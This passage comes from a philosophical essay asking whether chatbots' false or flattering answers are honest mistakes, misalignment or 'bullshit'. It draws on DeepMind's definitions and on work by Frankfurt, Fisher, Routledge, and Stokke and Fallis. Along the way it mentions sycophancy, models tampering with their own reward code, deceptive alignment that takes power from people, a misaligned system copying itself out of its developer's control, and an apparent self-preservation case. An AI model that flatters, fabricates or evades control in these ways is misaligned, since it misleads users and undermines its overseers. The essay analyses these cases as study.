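The main weakness of this case is that its short and precise definitions require the system to know different things. On the short definition, the system knows that it is causing harm or, in the example of the confident answers, that the answers are wrong. On the precise definition, the system only has to contain the factor that produced the output. A sycophantic chatbot contains the fact that the user likes the argument, but it may contain nothing about whether the argument is bad or about the money the user will lose by relying on it. Someone who lost his savings after an adviser praised his plan would want to know whether the adviser thought the plan was poor, and learning that the adviser had noticed his enthusiasm would not tell him.

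Indifference therefore counts as knowing in the sense that its cause is inside the system, where somebody could find it. This does not mean that the system knows its statement is false. A critic who denies that sycophantic chatbots knowingly mislead people could agree with the DeepMind researchers about everything that happens inside the model and disagree only about whether to call it "knowing".

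The researchers themselves need the ordinary sense of "knowingly" to describe the risk that concerns them most, which they call deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that differs from what its developers want, knows that it differs, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. The system has to recognise the conflict and act on it, so a goal that a probe could detect would not be enough. Misalignment in the wide sense also covers a chatbot that flatters its users by reflex, and "knowingly" would misdescribe the chatbot.

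The researchers keep the two together because small faults may grow into large ones. They cite work by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in settings that rewarded minor tricks such as sycophancy. The models later did some more serious things, occasionally tampering with their own code to change how it rewarded them. This suggests that sycophancy and sabotage can share a cause in training, but it is not evidence that a sycophantic model knows its flattery is untrue.

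### Whether any error remains honest

A false belief is also inside the system, so the wide sense of "know" may leave no honest mistakes. Suppose a medical handbook misprints a dose, the error spreads into a model's training data, and the model gives the wrong dose to anyone who asks. This is clearly an honest mistake. Yet the model's belief about the dose caused its answer, a probe could presumably detect the belief, and no developer would endorse it. The researchers also list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons. Taken literally, their definition makes the wrong dose a case of misalignment.

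The definition can survive this objection if the relevant factor is whatever made the answer harmful. The answer did harm because the dose was wrong, and nothing inside the model distinguishes this wrong dose from a right one, so somebody has to check it against the outside world. Similarly, the researchers say that if a system designs a new compound that turns out to be unexpectedly destructive, the reason for the harm is in the environment, and that such cases are generally mistakes. But on this reading, they can't also count every error in the training data as an intrinsic reason.

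A better way to draw the distinction may be to ask whether correct information would have corrected the output. This test is a reconstruction, but it fits the researchers' remark that mistakes happen because a system lacks capabilities or information, and it matches most of their verdicts. The power-grid agent would have spared the line if it had known about the maintenance, and the joke-teller would presumably have kept quiet if it had known about the funeral. A model with the right dose in its training data would have given the right dose. The biased lender would keep rejecting applicants however much it learned about their finances, as long as their protected status still influenced its assessment. The flatterer, as the researchers describe it, would keep flattering because the quality of the argument doesn't affect its answer. The share-trader is harder to classify, because telling it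 the law might change its belief, but the rewards would push it back towards fraud.

On this account, honest mistakes differ from sycophancy because only an honest speaker's statements respond to better information. Indifference to truth would then help separate misalignment from honest error, although the researchers never put it that way. Lies belong with sycophancy, since a liar who learns more does not become more truthful.

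### Glue on pizza

The researchers' example of a present-day mistake is harder to reconcile with their own test. They write that AI systems can fail to recognise sarcasm and repeat it as serious advice, such as the suggestion to add glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Unlike the funeral, the sarcasm was in text the system had processed. Language models learn from a great deal of online conversation, and a model might well register a joking tone without acting on it. If a probe could have detected the tone, the reason for the bad advice was intrinsic, and the case belongs with sycophancy. Otherwise, the system lacked the ability to recognise the joke, and the case is a mistake.

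The researchers assume the second possibility by describing the case as a failure to recognise sarcasm. They do not discuss what a probe would have found. By their definition, the same advice could be a mistake from a weak model and misalignment from a stronger one that noticed the joke. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people also excuse a child for repeating something they would blame an adult for repeating.

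A probe for sarcasm may not be the right one. The model could have rejected the advice without getting the joke if it knew that people should not eat glue. If someone had asked it directly whether glue was a safe ingredient, it might have said no. In that case it had the knowledge and did not use it, which looks like ignored belief. However, a man who serves beef to a friend he knows is vegetarian may simply have forgotten for a moment. He would be sorry once reminded, and we would not call him indifferent. The pizza advice was likewise absent-minded if a reminder would have changed it, and bullshit if not. Experimenters can test this by adding a reminder to the prompt.

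### True statements that harm nobody

DeepMind's definition of misalignment requires harm, and much bullshit does none. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot tells two users that their contracts are sound because both seem eager to sign. The first contract is sound, but the second is not, and the second user loses money. Only the second answer is misaligned behaviour under this definition, although the same process produced both. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that examining the model is enough, because identifying the misaligned answer requires reading the contracts. Frankfurt would call both answers bullshit, since for him the fault lies in how the speaker made the statement.

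One could reply that the researchers are writing about harm and don't need to classify a harmless answer. They are mainly concerned with severe harm, which they describe as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and they exclude anything that happens regularly, such as a car crash. An invented research finding about poetry workshops is far less serious, though they say their definitions also apply to lesser harms. For a developer, the model's tendency matters more than any one answer, and the harmless answer is as good a sign of it as the harmful one. A developer who reasons this way will call the model misaligned because of either answer. But this applies the label to indifference whether or not any harm follows, which changes the definition.

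### Two causes of one answer

The researchers caution that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", but their scheme leaves little room for a third category between misalignment and mistakes. Every cause is either intrinsic or extrinsic, because a system either could or could not predict a given factor in principle. The only overlap they illustrate is between misalignment and misuse, when a misaligned system enlists a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. Anyone who wants a separate category for indifference therefore has to argue that the researchers drew the line between misalignment and mistakes in the wrong place.

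The wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues, however, probably had two causes. The model seems not to have known the date, and an answer that is wrong for lack of information is a mistake. It also gave a date when the researchers had asked it to answer only if it knew, which suggests a habit that training had rewarded or failed to remove, and that is an intrinsic reason. Supplying the birthday would have corrected the answer. Training the model to admit ignorance would also have prevented it, along with wrong answers about other birthdays the model doesn't know. Answering without a belief can therefore be both a mistake and misalignment, while sycophancy is more clearly misalignment.

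### Other definitions of misalignment

Google DeepMind has not withdrawn the 2025 definition. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the 2025 paper as the best place to read their safety team's overall vision. Shah is the 2025 paper's lead author. But several other Google documents from 2025 and 2026 describe misalignment without a condition about knowledge.

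The differences began on the day the paper was announced. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the paper to the public, defines misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. Its example is a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the booking system to take occupied seats. It also calls the mistakes area "accidents". Two months earlier, Google DeepMind (2025) had described deceptive alignment as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. That is much narrower than containing a reason that a probe could find.

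Google's rules for its most capable models are even narrower in scope. The misalignment section of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, concerns AI agents that could become difficult to control, and it measures whether a model could reason well enough to evade oversight. The glossary of the April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), mentions "misaligned propensities" without a test of what the system knows, and there is no category for mistakes. Neither version replaces the 2025 definition, since both concern a few severe or significant risks and refer readers to the 2025 paper for ways of reducing them. A flattering answer about an essay would be outside their scope under any definition of misalignment.

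Shah and Farquhar also report investigations of suspicious behaviour in which their team asks whether "malign intent" caused it. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but ambiguous instructions turned out to explain its behaviour. This is a brief description of practical work, not a definition. Still, an investigation that looked only for malign intent or ambiguous instructions would miss a sycophantic chatbot, which has no malign intent and may have received clear instructions.

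Definitions based on goals are also common outside Google. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and misaligned if its goals are not the ones its designers intended. Under this definition, the model that gave the wrong dose is an aligned system that made a mistake, because it was trying to give the right dose. A chatbot that aims at approval is misaligned whatever it knows, so we don't need to stretch the word "know" to classify it that way.

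The drawback of a definition based on goals is that the chatbot must have goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that even current systems can be said to have them. They also consider the objection that an advanced AI's behaviour might come from many competing rules of thumb, each triggered by its context, with no consistent goal behind them. If a chatbot's flattery comes from such a rule, a definition based on goals may miss it, but the DeepMind definition would still cover it because it includes heuristics acquired in training.

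## The case that indifference counts as unknowing, or is no attitude at all

Many critics of the third category argue from a chatbot's possible lack of beliefs or attitudes. Some think that a system with no belief about an answer did not know that the answer was false, so its false statement is an error like any other. Others think that a system with no attitudes cannot be indifferent, because indifference is an attitude. A person can hold one view without the other. Someone who credits chatbots with many beliefs may still call a birthday that a chatbot made up a plain error, and someone who thinks chatbots are mindless may deny that they even make mistakes, if a mistake requires a false belief.

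### Errors without false beliefs

Google DeepMind's short definitions favour the view that indifference counts as unknowing. They require only that the system did not know its output would lead to harm, whereas an honest mistake in the ordinary sense requires a false belief. A model with no view about Kalai's birthday does not know that 3 July is wrong. If the answer harms anyone, it is therefore a mistake, which leaves no gap between misalignment and mistakes for a third category to fill. This reading uses the ordinary sense of "know" rather than the broader one in the paper's footnote.

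Pantsar and Fabry also describe chatbots' false statements as factual mistakes, which they say happen because chatbots work by detecting probable patterns in their training data.

The view is most persuasive if we think of a model's answer as an estimate. A census office that does not know a household's income may fill the gap with the average for similar households. The figure is usually wrong for that household, and nobody in the office believes it is exactly right, but it is the best figure available. Nobody would accuse the office of not caring about the truth. A language model that gives a likely-sounding date for an unfamiliar person could be doing something similar. Kalai and colleagues' finding that scoring only for accuracy rewards guessing fits this reading.

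However, a careful census office labels its estimates, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave its dates without any warning. Defenders of the plain-error view can answer that this was a second error of the same kind, because the model could not tell that it was guessing. One can test that claim by telling a model that wrong answers lose points. If it then declines the questions it would have got wrong, it could tell all along. Kalai and colleagues ran a mild version of this test when they told DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew, and it guessed anyway. That is some evidence that it could not tell, although a strong habit of answering would have had the same result.

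The plain-error view becomes trivial if it counts every failure as a missing ability. A sycophantic chatbot could then be said to lack the ability to disappoint people, and almost no failure short of deliberate sabotage would count as knowing. The view can therefore cover only cases where the system lacks the relevant belief, which excludes a system that represents the right answer but states a wrong one.

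When a model has no belief about the answer, the dispute matters less to developers than one might expect. No training set will contain every birthday, so both sides would want developers to teach the model to admit ignorance. They would still disagree about how to describe a model that has not yet learned to do so. The plain-error view does not cover lucky guesses, which involve no error.

### Whether a machine can be indifferent

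A thermometer takes no interest in the temperature, but it would be strange to call it indifferent. On the second view, it is just as strange to call a chatbot indifferent to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on Springer Nature Communities, briefly makes this case, objecting that Hicks and colleagues misapply Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. The post says the danger of such systems is that they simulate expertise without logical grounding.

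Fisher (2024) gives a more careful argument in the journal that published Hicks and colleagues. Her example of Frankfurt's bullshitter is a politician who tells a town's residents that they make it wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't care whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

Fisher observes that Hicks and colleagues count a speaker as indifferent to anything towards which he has no attitude, so a speaker with no attitudes at all qualifies automatically. One could insist that indifference requires a positive attitude, but Fisher accepts their definition and objects that bullshitting still requires saying something. On the usual philosophical view, nobody says anything without certain intentions. Wind whistling through trees does not say "shhh", even if it sounds that way, and stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" do not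 greet anyone. If a chatbot has no intentions, it says nothing, and so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that ChatGPT's sentences have meaning by the conventions of English, whatever goes on inside the program. Fisher accepts that ChatGPT can "say" things in this loose sense. But she points out that Hicks and colleagues are writing about bullshitting, an activity that needs someone to perform it, and a sentence can have meaning without having a speaker.

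Defenders of the third category do better to define it without reference to a speaker. DeVilling does this by treating bullshit as a mode of production, which allows for "bullshit without bullshitter". On this view, the fault lies in how a text is produced, so nobody needs to have the wrong attitude. The wind and the stones are not a problem, since they produce no text that anyone would take as an answer to a question. Fisher's argument then counts against the word "indifferent" but leaves open whether some machine-made text has the fault Frankfurt noticed in human speech.

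*Machine Bullshit*, by contrast, treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. That avoids the objection about speakers but requires evidence that the systems have beliefs to disregard.

### Is every mindless text soft bullshit?

Anything without a mind lacks both a concern for truth and an intention to mislead, so it seems to fit the definition of soft bullshit. This is the best answer to the complaint that machines have no attitudes, because the definition does not require any. But it also threatens to make the category trivial. Dictionaries and railway departures boards lack concern for truth too, and if that is enough, everything they display is soft bullshit.

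Hicks and colleagues meant their reply about the rock to exclude such cases, but a program that writes weather bulletins has every feature the reply relies on. The program turns a table of forecast figures into sentences such as "Rain will reach the coast by noon." Nobody wrote that sentence in advance, people read it as a statement, and the program's makers wanted it to sound natural. Yet it would be absurd to call the bulletin bullshit, even if the rain never came.

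The obvious difference is that the program's forecast changes when the figures do. This suggests a way to define indifference for a system that may have no beliefs. One can vary the information the system holds, instead of the speaker's beliefs, and see whether its statements change. A chatbot that recommends the same investment whether the accounts it is given show a profit or a loss fails this test, as would a person who read the accounts and ignored them.

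By this standard, a thermometer is a poor example for critics of the third category, because its reading changes with the temperature. A dictionary's entries are fixed once printed, but its editors based them on evidence. A stopped clock is a closer parallel to bullshit, since it shows the same time regardless of the actual time. We call it broken because its makers meant it to keep time. We would judge a clock with painted hands differently if a shop sold it as a working clock.

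Soft bullshit therefore need not include every mindless text. But every machine lacks concern for truth, so something else has to distinguish the weather program from a careless chatbot, such as whether the output depends on evidence. A critic could accept this and still object that "indifference" is a metaphor. That objection would be about vocabulary, which matters when an official scheme depends on what a system knew.

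### Answers that nobody checked

Fisher proposes her own replacement, mindless bullshitting. A model does this when it issues "propositional content in response to fact-seeking prompts" without first assessing whether the content is true. Propositional content is content that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Her definition does not require the model to be a speaker or to say anything. It also excludes fiction, because someone who asks for a story does not want reliable information.

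Fisher thinks the definition keeps the spirit of Frankfurt's account because of two similarities between chatbots and human bullshitters. A chatbot's sentence has the same role in a conversation as a person's answer would have, because developers designed the program to give convincing answers. She asks whether any available information that would confirm or refute an answer constrains the model's output. She treats a procedure for verifying answers as the machine's counterpart to a person's concern for truth.

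Fisher concludes that language models can bullshit but need not. As far as anyone knows, she says, predicting the next word involves assessing only which words are probable, so a model that does nothing else bullshits whenever someone asks it a factual question. A developer can stop this by adding checks. A program might compare a draft answer with published sources and remove or flag anything doubtful before the user sees it. Alternatively, a model might identify a factual question at the start and send it to a search engine or to mathematical software such as Wolfram Alpha. Fisher agrees with Hicks and colleagues that such connections sometimes fail, but she thinks a model that uses one successfully has stopped bullshitting.

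In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that it had happened in the summer of 1992, apparently at a garden party, and that Major had come out soaked and smiling. When she asked again a month later, it said that there was no record of the event and that she might be misremembering. Fisher wondered whether ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but acknowledged that other users were still getting false accounts from similar prompts. A single reply on each date can't show that anything had changed, so the case illustrates the contrast she has in mind but isn't evidence for it.

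Fisher's definition does not require the answers to be true or the sources to be good. A model that repeats a misprint from a reliable encyclopaedia makes an error, and so does a model that repeats a false claim from a poor source, just as a gullible person who repeats a rumour is not bullshitting. Fisher also imagines a model that checks its answers and releases only the false ones, and suggests that this would be something like lying. Her view supports the plain-error reading, but only for answers that have gone through some check.

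Her definition fits a chatbot that has no belief about a claim better than one that ignores its belief. Suppose a chatbot looks up an engine's service record, finds a fault, and tells the customer that the engine is sound because he seems keen to buy the car. The definition does not count it as a mindless bullshitter, because it has assessed the claim. Yet it resembles the used-car dealer, whom we might well accuse of bullshit. Fisher's explanation, that the information should constrain the output, handles the case better. A revised definition could exempt a chatbot only if the result of its assessment affects its answer.

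It is also unclear what counts as an assessment. Fisher accepts that a model passing on the result of a calculation is not bullshitting, even though a calculator does not usually check the answer it works out. Working something out by a suitable method must then be a way of assessing it. A language model might therefore assess some claims in the course of predicting words, and one would have to examine the model to find out. Fisher's claim that unchecked models bullshit by default depends on whether they assess claims in this way.

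The definition does not make every mindless text bullshit. The weather program's sentences don't count, because they come from forecast figures. The answers of a toy that says "It is certain" to any question do count, provided that someone asks it a factual question in earnest. Fisher leaves open whether the toy and the politician do the same thing or whether "bullshitting" applies to machines only as a metaphor. She thinks the answer depends on where the danger lies. If the danger is simply that someone or something makes claims without regard to truth, one term could cover both, but if it lies in the bullshitter's character, machines need a different term.

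### Judging the text instead of the process

Gunkel and Coghlan, in *Cut the crap* (2025), also reject the claim that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit, but for different reasons, and they agree that some of it is. They propose identifying bullshit by faults in the text, such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity", rather than by whether the system was indifferent to truth. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, a talk to the Australasian Association of Philosophy in July, sets out three reasons they give for this.

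First, models that developers have fine-tuned to give correct answers appear to track the truth. Calling them wholly indifferent to it is therefore misleading, and an account based on indifference can't explain the bullshit they still produce. Second, a human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, but whether a language model could is highly contentious, so comparing the two makes the model seem more human than the evidence warrants. Third, a good account should classify some output as bullshit and some as not.

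Wyatt illustrates the third reason with two requests. ChatGPT is asked for five recent articles on a theory of truth and lists five that do not exist. When a user asks Claude to review a draft paper as a severe referee would, it finds flaws that the paper's author had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both answers bullshit, though most people would use the word only for the list of fake articles.

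Defenders of the third category can answer the first and third reasons by giving up the claim that chatbots always bullshit. Wyatt concedes that a more sophisticated account of the process might answer them. Fisher offers such an account, in which the verdict depends on how the model produced an answer but can still differ from one answer to another.

The second reason is harder to answer. We call a person deaf but not a stone, though neither can hear, because a person might have been able to hear. If indifference is like deafness, a system that could never care about truth is not indifferent to it. But we also use such words for machines that people could have built differently. A camera that records only shades of grey is colour-blind in a clear sense. Similarly, developers could have built a chatbot whose answers depended more closely on evidence, so a defender can call the one they did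 build indifferent by comparison. The description still implies no feelings, so it should not lead anyone to think of the chatbot as a person.

Gunkel and Coghlan do not give a detailed account of bullshit in texts, and Wyatt tries to supply one. He starts from the philosopher Florian Cova's view that bullshit at first looks like an interesting contribution to an inquiry but proves much less interesting on inspection. In one example, a tourist in Nice points at a line on a French menu. The waiter tells him it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and he receives sardines in oil. Cova notes that the name does track the truth, since an experienced diner could guess the dish from it. If the name is still bullshit, then bullshit does not require a disregard for truth.

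Wyatt simplifies this by defining an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented reading list is bullshit and the referee's report is not. The definition works less well for the menu, because the tourist does learn that the dish comes from the sea, which is useful to anyone deciding what to eat. Cova's wording works better for the menu, which is his own example, because it requires only that the assertion be much less interesting than it looked.

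Wyatt proposes that a system is engaged in the activity of bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles from 2000 to 2025 and taught never to decline a question. Asked when Sally Hemings was born, it will almost certainly invent a year, while a model trained on early American history that answers only when it has the information will not. Chatbots are therefore bullshitters only in a weak sense, disposed to bullshit in some contexts and not in others. The threshold of one half is convenient, but it oddly excludes a model that is wrong about 40% of the medicines it describes and never warns anyone.

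Judging texts avoids disputes about machine minds, but it doesn't show whether a system knew what it was doing. The chatbot that repeats a misprinted dose in good faith does not further the inquiry of a nurse who wants the safe dose, so its answer is bullshit by Wyatt's definition. A deliberate lie about the dose would also be bullshit. A random date that happened to be someone's birthday would not be, since the person asking would have the right answer. The definition groups honest mistakes with lies and leaves out lucky guesses, whereas Frankfurt wanted to distinguish all three. It may still be a good definition of what users complain about, but anyone sorting harm into misalignment and mistakes would also have to ask how the system came to give each bad answer.

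### Motives and functions

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks what it means to call bullshit on a program and when doing so is a good idea. His premises are that the accuser has to understand how language models work and what they produce, and has to be able to recognise bullshit. He offers a guide to making the accusation and warns in his title against making it too eagerly. Hicks and colleagues could accept both premises, since their paper describes how the models work and then defines bullshit, but they would have to disagree with Tigard about particular cases.

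Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, complains that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms only in part or not at all. His complaint is understandable for Gunkel and Coghlan, who change the subject from the process to the text. Fisher confronts the negative sense of indifference, but her main proposal is a new definition, which a defender of the old one need not accept.

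Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, argues in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Times Higher Education, 2025) that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. Bullshit threatens respect for truth because the bullshitter pursues some ulterior motive without regard to what is true. Without that motive, Routledge argues, the concept loses its moral force. For example, an actor rehearsing a script is not bullshitting, even though he is indifferent to the truth of his lines. Routledge concludes that chatbots are not bullshitting either, because they have no motive that threatens the truth. He acknowledges that they have biases, some of them due to their owners' politics, but says that a bias need not involve indifference to truth.

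Defenders of soft bullshit don't need motives to explain why the actor isn't bullshitting. His audience knows that he isn't making claims, which is also why Frankfurt excuses bull sessions. People do, however, take a chatbot's answer to a factual question as a claim. Frankfurt's example of Pascal, who had no evident ulterior motive, also counts against Routledge's reading. That reading does fit Frankfurt's claim that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about his enterprise, so the tension between Frankfurt's two conditions reappears here. Companies that sell chatbots also have motives, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu rely on these when they attribute the indifference to the designers.

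Routledge also denies that a system without understanding must be indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. A model can therefore track truth indirectly, with an accuracy that depends on its training data and fine-tuning. Hicks and colleagues regard such accuracy as a by-product, but a by-product can be dependable, as it is with the compass.

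Routledge's compass comparison also shows the limits of this reasoning. Magnetic north and geographic north are close enough for most travellers, but they diverge badly near the poles, and a traveller can't tell this from the needle. Similarly, probable sentences and true sentences coincide for famous plays, because many people have written about them correctly. They differ for the birthday of a little-known person, yet the model may answer just as fluently. The comparison is therefore a good reply to the claim that all chatbot output is bullshit, but it doesn't help with the cases that prompted the claim.

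In the academic article, Routledge sets the argument within philosophical theories of function. He draws on Larry Wright, who held in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Routledge also draws on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who connect an artefact's function to a plan for its use that designers pass on to users. These theories apply to things without minds, so they can be used to ask what a chatbot is for without attributing attitudes to it.

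Either theory undermines the claim that chatbots exist only to sound human. If companies keep and improve a model partly because it answers correctly, then giving correct answers helps explain why it is there, which makes this one of its functions on Wright's account. If a company tells customers to use its chatbot for research, informing them is part of the plan. An invented reference would then be a malfunction, much as the word "hallucination" suggests and Hicks and colleagues deny. But on Wright's account, guessing could also be a function. If a model guesses because its developers kept the versions that scored best on tests that reward guessing, then guessing helps explain why the model is there. A confident wrong date would then be the normal result of something the developers selected, even if none of them wanted it.

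Routledge also objects on practical grounds that calling chatbots bullshit is counterproductive in education. He thinks the label suits universities that want to ban AI or design assessments around it, and makes it harder to teach students to question what AI tells them. He suggests replacing the general insult with narrower terms. "Botsplaining" is an explanation that sounds confident but has no basis, and "botlicking" is the flattery in a sycophantic answer. Botsplaining often involves absent belief and botlicking can involve ignored belief, so he keeps much of what the third category was meant to describe while rejecting its name.

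## Whether a statement can be both a lie and indifferent to truth

Routledge's "botlicking" raises a difficulty that changing the vocabulary does not remove. If a chatbot represents the right answer but tells the user the opposite to please them, its statement ignores its belief, but it also looks like a lie. The philosopher Kotzee gives two main reasons why someone may assert a falsehood. They may be mistaken, or they may deliberately say what they know is false. Indifference to truth is a separate third reason only if it excludes both of these. Frankfurt originally thought it did, but several philosophers, eventually including Frankfurt himself, have disagreed.

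### Honest people who utter bullshit

In his 2002 essay *Deeper into Bullshit*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that an honest person can utter bullshit. If an honest reader believes something a bullshitter wrote and repeats it, she shows no disregard for truth, but Cohen thinks that what she repeats is still bullshit. He also thinks that someone who speaks with complete indifference to truth but happens to say something true has not uttered bullshit, in his sense of the word.

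Cohen noted that the Oxford English Dictionary defines bullshit first as "nonsense, rubbish" and then as "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Insincerity depends on the speaker's state of mind, as Frankfurt's account requires, but whether a text is nonsense does not depend on who produced it. Cohen was mainly interested in a kind of academic nonsense he called unclarifiable unclarity, meaning text that nobody can make clear without turning it into a different claim. He borrowed a test for it from Arthur J. Brown, which is to add the word "not" to a statement, or remove it, and see whether the statement's plausibility changes. If it doesn't, the reader has not grasped any point in the original. Cohen expected the test to catch Alan Sokal's parody of postmodern writing about physics, published in the journal *Social Text* in 1996.

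Frankfurt replied the same year. As Prospect reports, he objected that Cohen had declined to define clarity, and asked how unclear a text must be and how anyone could know it was beyond clarification. A text may seem obscure at first because it is original. Brown's test partly answers these questions, but its result depends on the reader. A beginner might see no difference between a theorem and its negation, but that would not be a fault in the theorem.

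The honest reader is a good counterexample to Frankfurt's claim to have found the essence of bullshit. According to *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025), Frankfurt accepted that Cohen had identified another kind. But the honest reader does not show that a statement can be honest and indifferent to truth at once, because Cohen's bullshit is a fault in texts and does not require indifference. Cohen used such cases against Frankfurt in a first draft, then realised that the two of them were describing different things. Unclarity would not explain the invented birthdays either, because "3 July" is clear and adding "not" to it makes the claim far more plausible.

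### Liars who do not care about the truth

In his reply, which *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) quotes, Frankfurt also concedes that some bullshitters lie. He presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so he counts their advertisements as bullshit. Some of them also know unwelcome facts about the product, and he says these advertisers "end up not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well."

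This looks like a reversal, since the original essay gave the liar and the bullshitter different attitudes towards the truth. The essay did not distinguish knowing that a statement is false from taking that knowledge into account when choosing to say it. The advertiser believes that his slogan is untrue, but this belief does not affect his choice of it. Stokke and Fallis point out that someone can know whether something is the case without caring about it.

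The first of Stokke and Fallis's two fuller examples extends Frankfurt's case of the Fourth of July orator. Their orator tells her audience that George Washington chopped down a cherry tree. She has done extensive research on Washington and firmly believes the story is false, but tells it because it makes her look patriotic. Stokke and Fallis count this as a lie because she asserts something she believes is false, and as bullshit because she does not care whether anyone believes it.

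The orator's indifference to being believed weakens the example, because the traditional definition of lying requires an intention to be believed. She is therefore both a liar and a bullshitter only under definitions of lying that don't require an intention to deceive.

The second example avoids this problem. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago. She tells him it is always raining there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. She needs Tom to believe her, so this is a lie on the traditional definition. She also seems not to care about Chicago's weather, and would presumably have said the same if she had thought it was true. If so, her statement is both a lie and indifferent to truth, like the advertiser's.

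Some philosophers define bullshit so that it excludes cases like this. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, ranks forms of deception by how much they damage a speaker's credibility. We can trust someone who merely misleads us to assert only what he believes. We can trust a bullshitter not to assert what he believes is false, and we cannot trust a liar at all. This ranking is a reasonable guide for hearers, who have more to fear from Louise than from someone who talks without knowing. But it classes Louise as only a liar, and so leaves out that her beliefs about the weather had no influence on her sales talk.

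### Speakers who take care to be accurate

Thomas Carson, another critic of Frankfurt, agrees that a speaker can lie and bullshit at once. He also argues that people can bullshit while taking great care to say only true things, as in some evasive answers. Suppose an interviewer asks a minister whether she will raise taxes, and she replies with five accurate figures about economic growth and never mentions taxes. Her staff checked each figure because newspapers would publicize an error, and she would have dropped any she believed was wrong. Many listeners would still call the answer bullshit.

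Briciu notes that Carson and Jörg Meibauer disagree about whether evasive answers are bullshit, and that such disputes may never be resolved if philosophers cannot agree on which cases a theory has to explain. Florian Cova partly sides with Carson, since he thinks some clear examples of bullshit track the truth. In *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), he mentions graphs that are literally true but present their data deceptively.

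If the minister's answer is bullshit, Frankfurt was wrong to make indifference to truth essential to bullshit. But her example does not show that a statement can be indifferent to truth and also depend on the speaker's beliefs. Her figures depend on her beliefs, and she disregards the interviewer's question rather than the truth. Anyone who wants a category for speech that ignores the truth can exclude her answer and call it misleading, like the answer of a chatbot that misleads its user with accurate statements.

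Stokke and Fallis built their earlier 2017 account around this kind of disregard. They argued that a bullshitter is indifferent to inquiry, the shared project of finding out what is true by talking, which they divided into the particular questions under discussion. The minister is not trying to settle the question about taxes. The orator is not trying to settle any question about Washington, and would tell any story that made her look patriotic.

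On the 2017 account, Louise is lying but not bullshitting. She starts a small inquiry into the weather in Chicago and cares how it ends, because she wants Tom to conclude that it always rains there and buy an umbrella. Stokke and Fallis distinguish two readings of the claim that she wants to answer the question with something she believes is false. The correct reading is that she wants Tom to accept a particular answer, which she happens to believe is false. It would be wrong to read the claim as saying that she wants the answer to be false, since she could sell the umbrella just as well if it were true.

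This account separates lying from most bullshit, but it does so by changing what the speaker is indifferent to. Louise cares which answer Tom accepts, but that doesn't make her care whether it is true. If the purpose is to identify statements that the truth did not influence, her statement belongs with the orator's. Stokke and Fallis came to doubt their earlier view for a similar reason, and in 2025 they explored a different view.

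### The counterfactual test

The simple test for indifference is whether the speaker would have said something else if he had believed otherwise. In another of Stokke and Fallis's examples, children deliberately send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun. Had they believed that the library was in that direction, they would have pointed somewhere else, so by this test they are not indifferent to the truth.

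Most liars are not like these children. Stokke and Fallis imagine that Ben invites Jerry to dinner. Jerry would rather stay home and watch television, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. He would have said the same thing if it were true. By the simple test, Jerry is therefore as indifferent to truth as Louise, and so is nearly everyone who tells a convenient lie.

One could accept this result, as Fallis did in an earlier paper. Neither Jerry nor Louise wants to say something false for its own sake; each puts another aim ahead of the truth. We may treat them differently only because Jerry is sparing his friend's feelings while Louise is after money. In that case, Frankfurt identified a feature of ordinary lying rather than an alternative to it.

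Stokke and Fallis's new proposal is to compare the speaker's reasons as well as the words. A speaker *S* who says *p* is not guided by the truth if both of these conditions hold:

- If *S* believed that *p* was true, *S* would say *p* for reasons *R*.
- If *S* believed that *p* was false, *S* would say *p* for the same reasons *R*.

Louise meets both conditions, because she would mention the rain to sell the umbrella whatever she believed. Jerry lies to get out of the invitation, but he does not meet both conditions if we assume that, had he really had a prior engagement, he would have mentioned it to inform Ben of it.

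One objection is that Louise might also have had a better reason for her statement if she had believed it, namely that it was true. Stokke and Fallis reply that even if it really did always rain in Chicago, one could still complain to Louise, "You're just saying that it's always raining to sell the umbrella!" It would be odd to make the same complaint to Jerry if he really was having dinner with his mother. But they admit in a footnote that this depends on how we fill out the story. If Jerry's overriding aim was to avoid Ben's house, he was arguably bullshitting as well.

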